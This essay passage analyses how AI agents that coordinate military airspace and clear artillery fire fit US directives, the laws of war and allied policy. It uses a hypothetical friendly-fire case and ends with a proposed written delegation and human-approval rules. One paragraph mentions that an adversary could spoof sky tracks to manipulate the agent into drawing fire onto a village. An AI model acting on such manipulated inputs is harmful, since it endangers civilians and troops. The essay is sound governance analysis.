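A new definition of "weapon system" could also extend the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software behind an attack should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. An airspace agent combines sensor data and affects when the battery may fire, but it doesn't choose the target, so it would be a borderline case. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander.

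As the directive is now worded, an agent could remove the last restriction on artillery fire without a weapons review, because the agent is not a weapon. A force could close this gap itself by treating software that clears fires as if the directive covered it. An agent that only moves survey drones could receive a lighter review.

### A clear sky and a shell on the wrong people

Suppose a short-staffed commander lets the agent declare the valley's airspace clear for fires without asking anyone. To make room for the shells, the agent moves the special operations drone behind a ridge. The drone's two operators lose their radio link and drive 400 metres to regain it. They stop close to the target the patrol has reported. The agent finds no aircraft near the shells' path and sends "clear". The battery fires, and a shell kills both operators.

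The agent correctly answered that the airspace was clear. It tracked only airspace users, and the operators were not in the air. The battery took the answer to mean that it was safe to fire. The agent's instruction to the drone had also sent the operators towards the target, an effect that the agent's model of the valley did not include.

| Person | What they decided | What an investigator would ask |
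|---|---|---|
| Commander | To let the agent send "clear" without a person | Did the commander know what the agent could not see? |
| Coordinator on duty | Not to intervene | Did the display show that the operators had moved, and was there time to act? |
| Battery commander | To fire after receiving the message | Who had checked the ground around the target? |
| Developer | To define "clear" as no aircraft near the shells' path | Did the message state that limit? |
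| Tester | To approve the agent without a trial in which operators had to move | Had anyone pointed out that moving a drone can move its crew? |

Each of these decisions looks defensible by itself, so blame is hard to assign. The agent's log could help. If it shows that the program received a report of the operators' new position and discarded it, the developer and the tester have the most to explain. If the operators never reported their move, attention shifts to them and to the procedures their command gave them. If an earlier trial had shown the same failure and the commander had read the result, the decision to use the agent anyway matters most.

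The law of armed conflict gives the dead operators limited protection because its rules on attacks mainly protect civilians from attacks by either side, not soldiers from their own artillery. An investigator would more likely ask whether someone had been negligent or had broken orders, safety rules or the rules of engagement. The duty of care in Directive 3000.09 also makes those questions relevant, but if the agent is not a weapon, that duty may apply only to the people who operated the guns.

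The White House memorandum adds less accountability than its language suggests. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, welcome its emphasis on placing accountability for AI within the human chain of command. But the sentence that holds commanders accountable refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not directly cover a shell that hits the wrong people, so ordinary military law would determine who is responsible for the operators' deaths.

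### If the shell hits civilians

Suppose the shell hits a family sheltering in a farmhouse near the target. The main duties are set out in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts the core of these duties as binding.

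These duties fall on the people who planned and approved the fire mission. The agent's message fulfills none of these duties, because clear airspace is no evidence of who is in the farmhouse. A battery commander who skipped the other checks because the agent reported "clear" would have failed to take precautions, even if the agent worked perfectly.

The agent could still affect what counts as feasible. Suppose the drone's camera had shown the family entering the house, and the agent had used the video only to locate the drone. The force would then have held information that could have stopped the attack. A court might not blame any individual, because nobody in the battery had seen the video, but the force would struggle to argue that checking had been impossible. A coordinating agent should therefore pass on possible signs of civilians near a target, even though judging them is not its job.

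Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew, intended or recklessly ignored, so several people's modest mistakes can together cause a death without any of them committing a crime. Command responsibility, under which a commander may be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, fits poorly because a program can't commit a crime. The commander's own decision to use the agent is easier to examine. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever wrote the software, and may owe compensation.

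In an example from Just Security, an officer approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the approval still makes the officer responsible. The same problem arises in the valley whenever conditions change after the commander has approved the agent's rules. Delegating authority for a short period reduces the problem by leaving less time for conditions to change.

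*Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, published by MeriTalk, reports that under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, development teams are fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI has generated or changed. A person must approve any AI-made change to a safety-critical function, and the team must record the models and significant datasets it used. Those records would help an investigator find out who defined "clear". But accountability for code is narrower than accountability for a death, because the code met its specification and the fault lay partly in how other people understood the result.

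In a letter about the pending revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, and that an adversary might therefore cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and his questions covered target recommendations as well as weapons. According to his office, he also asked what protects civilians in host countries. If an enemy learned that the agent ignores people on the ground, it could try to draw fire onto a village by placing false tracks in the sky that force drone crews to move.

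### American, British, NATO and Australian positions

The Pentagon's statements about human control of AI are difficult to reconcile. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official, however, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

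The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also includes a project called Agent Network, which is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In June, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, described a network of agents that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of "every targeting decision". Letting a helicopter into the valley is not a targeting decision, and it is debatable whether clearing the air for a battery, the coordinator's most dangerous function, is one. Stanley's assurance may therefore not cover that function.

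Some senior officers are more cautious. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of U.S. Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets, but he said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American one. The policy also sets ethical principles for military AI in general, one of which calls for clearly established human responsibility. It therefore gives more guidance on an unarmed coordinator than Directive 3000.09 does, though it does not specify which clearances need a person.

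NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, also require clear human responsibility and cover more than weapons. Each member still decides how to apply them.

In 2019, Australia told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that it exercises control through a whole system, including legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. Under that approach, human control does not require a person to approve each action. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, takes the stricter view that a human should remain the ultimate decision-maker. Visser works for the Australian Defence Force but was not stating its policy. Visser argues that software may interpret data and propose actions for a unit that has lost contact with headquarters, even for longer than a full planning cycle, as long as a person keeps the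 authority to judge and direct.

These positions differ more in wording than in what they would require in the valley. All of them make people answerable, and none clearly settles whether an agent may grant airspace by itself. The differences would matter most in a coalition. If the helicopter is British and one drone is Australian, Britain and Australia may each set their own conditions for accepting instructions from an American agent. Because the two governments won't resolve a legal disagreement in ten minutes, the agent must have those conditions before the first emergency.

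### Who commands an uncrewed aircraft

Moving a drone out of a volume of airspace may be airspace control, but sending it on a different mission is command. An agent could confuse the two, especially when several people already have some claim to direct the drone.

CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* compares two ways to command the uncrewed jets that the U.S. Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters. A pilot who leads them from a cockpit can respond quickly to nearby events. Staff in a command centre can see more of the battle and move aircraft between missions. In one example, F-35 fighters and their uncrewed jets are hunting enemy aircraft when an attack threatens a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. A command centre could send the uncrewed jets to protect it, but the F-35s would then continue at greater risk. CSIS recommends giving command to the pilot for missions where timing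 is critical and to the command centre for missions where the force needs to concentrate its effort.

In one of Visser's scenarios, an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat recommends a change of formation. The commander of the manned fighters keeps control of the mission but authorises the aircraft to make small manoeuvres. For an airspace coordinator, this becomes difficult when a small manoeuvre crosses a boundary, because the mission commander can approve the move but has no authority over the neighbouring volume of airspace.

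| Who commands the drone | Advantage in the valley | Whom the coordinating agent should normally instruct |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot in a nearby aircraft | Quick response to a local threat | The pilot, who may already be busy |
| A command centre | A view of other missions that may need the drone | The centre, if the link is working |
| The ground unit that launched it | Knowledge of what the patrol needs to see | The drone's operators |

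Sending instructions through the drone's commander takes time, so the agent needs prior consent to move the drone directly in the last half minute before a predicted collision. The drone should then ignore other movement orders until it is out of danger, because the pilot and the agent could otherwise give it opposite orders, as the controller and the collision-avoidance system did to the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. The drone should also tell its commander what happened.

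A new American command may complicate the delegation of this authority. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's details were still unsettled in December. If its job is to provide drones and software, it would resemble a supplier more than a battlefield commander. The airspace control authority should still decide whether to use the command's agent in a particular valley, because that authority knows who else will be flying there.

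### What a written delegation should contain

A commander who lets an agent act should write down exactly what it may do, in a form a tired officer can read in a minute. The entries below are examples for the valley.

| Item | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | From the valley mouth to the landing site, from the ground to 6,800 feet | The agent moves an aircraft in someone else's airspace |
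| Duration | 06:00 to 12:00 today | The agent keeps using rules written for yesterday's battle |
| Users | The helicopter and the battalion's drone, plus the special operations drone while its commander consents | The agent instructs an aircraft whose owner never agreed |
| Permitted decisions | Grant and renew leases, and move either drone up to 500 metres within reserved airspace | The agent uses every power that its software happens to have |
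| Decisions for a person | Clearing fires, delaying a casualty flight, or sending the patrol's only drone home | The agent reaches a neat solution at the patrol's expense |
| Priorities | Urgent casualties and troops in contact come first, then surveillance, then resupply; an officer settles any clash between the first two | The agent invents an answer to a question that nobody settled |
| Withdrawal | Any agreed trigger, or any change to the software | An officer argues about reliability while aircraft converge |
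| Records | Every input, decision, rule and software version, with a copy outside the agent's computer | The only evidence disappears with the agent |
| Named officer | The captain on duty, and the captain's named relief | Everyone assumes that someone else was responsible |

The named officer needs the power and the means to stop the agent. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. An officer at a distant headquarters who receives a weekly report would not have that ability, nor would an officer in the valley whose only option was to telephone the supplier. When a shift ends, the next officer should accept the delegation by name. If nobody does, the agent should stop granting new leases, as it would if it lost its link.

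The document should state the software version because a supplier could otherwise change what the commander had approved. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Even when Washington has approved a new version, the officer in the valley has to know that it has arrived, and the delegation should lapse until the officer accepts it.

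The document should also define its terms. In the artillery case, "clear" should have read "no known aircraft near the shells' path; ground not checked". This takes a few more seconds to read, but the battery then knows which check remains.

### How wide the delegation should be

The best argument for wider delegation is that officers can approve clearances without judging them. An officer who approves a screenful of clearances without time to read them takes the blame for a collision but did nothing to prevent it. A commander who spends an hour setting the agent's limits, with advice from pilots and gunners, may put more thought into each clearance than a hurried officer could at the time. Every decision would then follow the same written rules, and investigators could find out whether the agent or the rules were at fault. Human approval also takes time, and it does not make an operation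 safer if a wounded soldier dies because a helicopter had to wait for a routine clearance.

Those who want a person to approve every clearance can reply that airspace disputes that look like calculations are often about who should bear a risk. Visser argues that deciding what matters most depends on context that software cannot reliably weigh. An officer can hear fear in a pilot's voice, question an order that makes no sense, and explain the decision afterwards to a dead soldier's family. Officers who make these decisions daily also keep the skill they will need when the software fails. Someone who must approve each clearance also has a reason to notice when there are too many.

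The main drawback of the human rule is the workload it creates for supervisors. If each user needs a new clearance every five minutes, the valley's five users need one a minute, which is about as many as one supervisor can check in time to veto. Fifty users would need ten supervisors, who would then have to coordinate with each other. The rule is therefore practical in the valley, where the decisions are hardest, but not in heavy routine traffic, even though most decisions there are easy.

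This favours delegating by type of decision. A person should approve any decision that makes firing possible or makes a casualty wait, and an agent could handle routine airspace leases for resupply and survey drones. The boundary between the two types depends on how many disputes a commander can settle in advance with written priorities. A force could measure this by having two experienced officers separately apply those priorities to a hundred past disputes. An agent could probably handle the kinds of dispute on which the officers agree, but the rest should go to a person because the priorities don't settle them.
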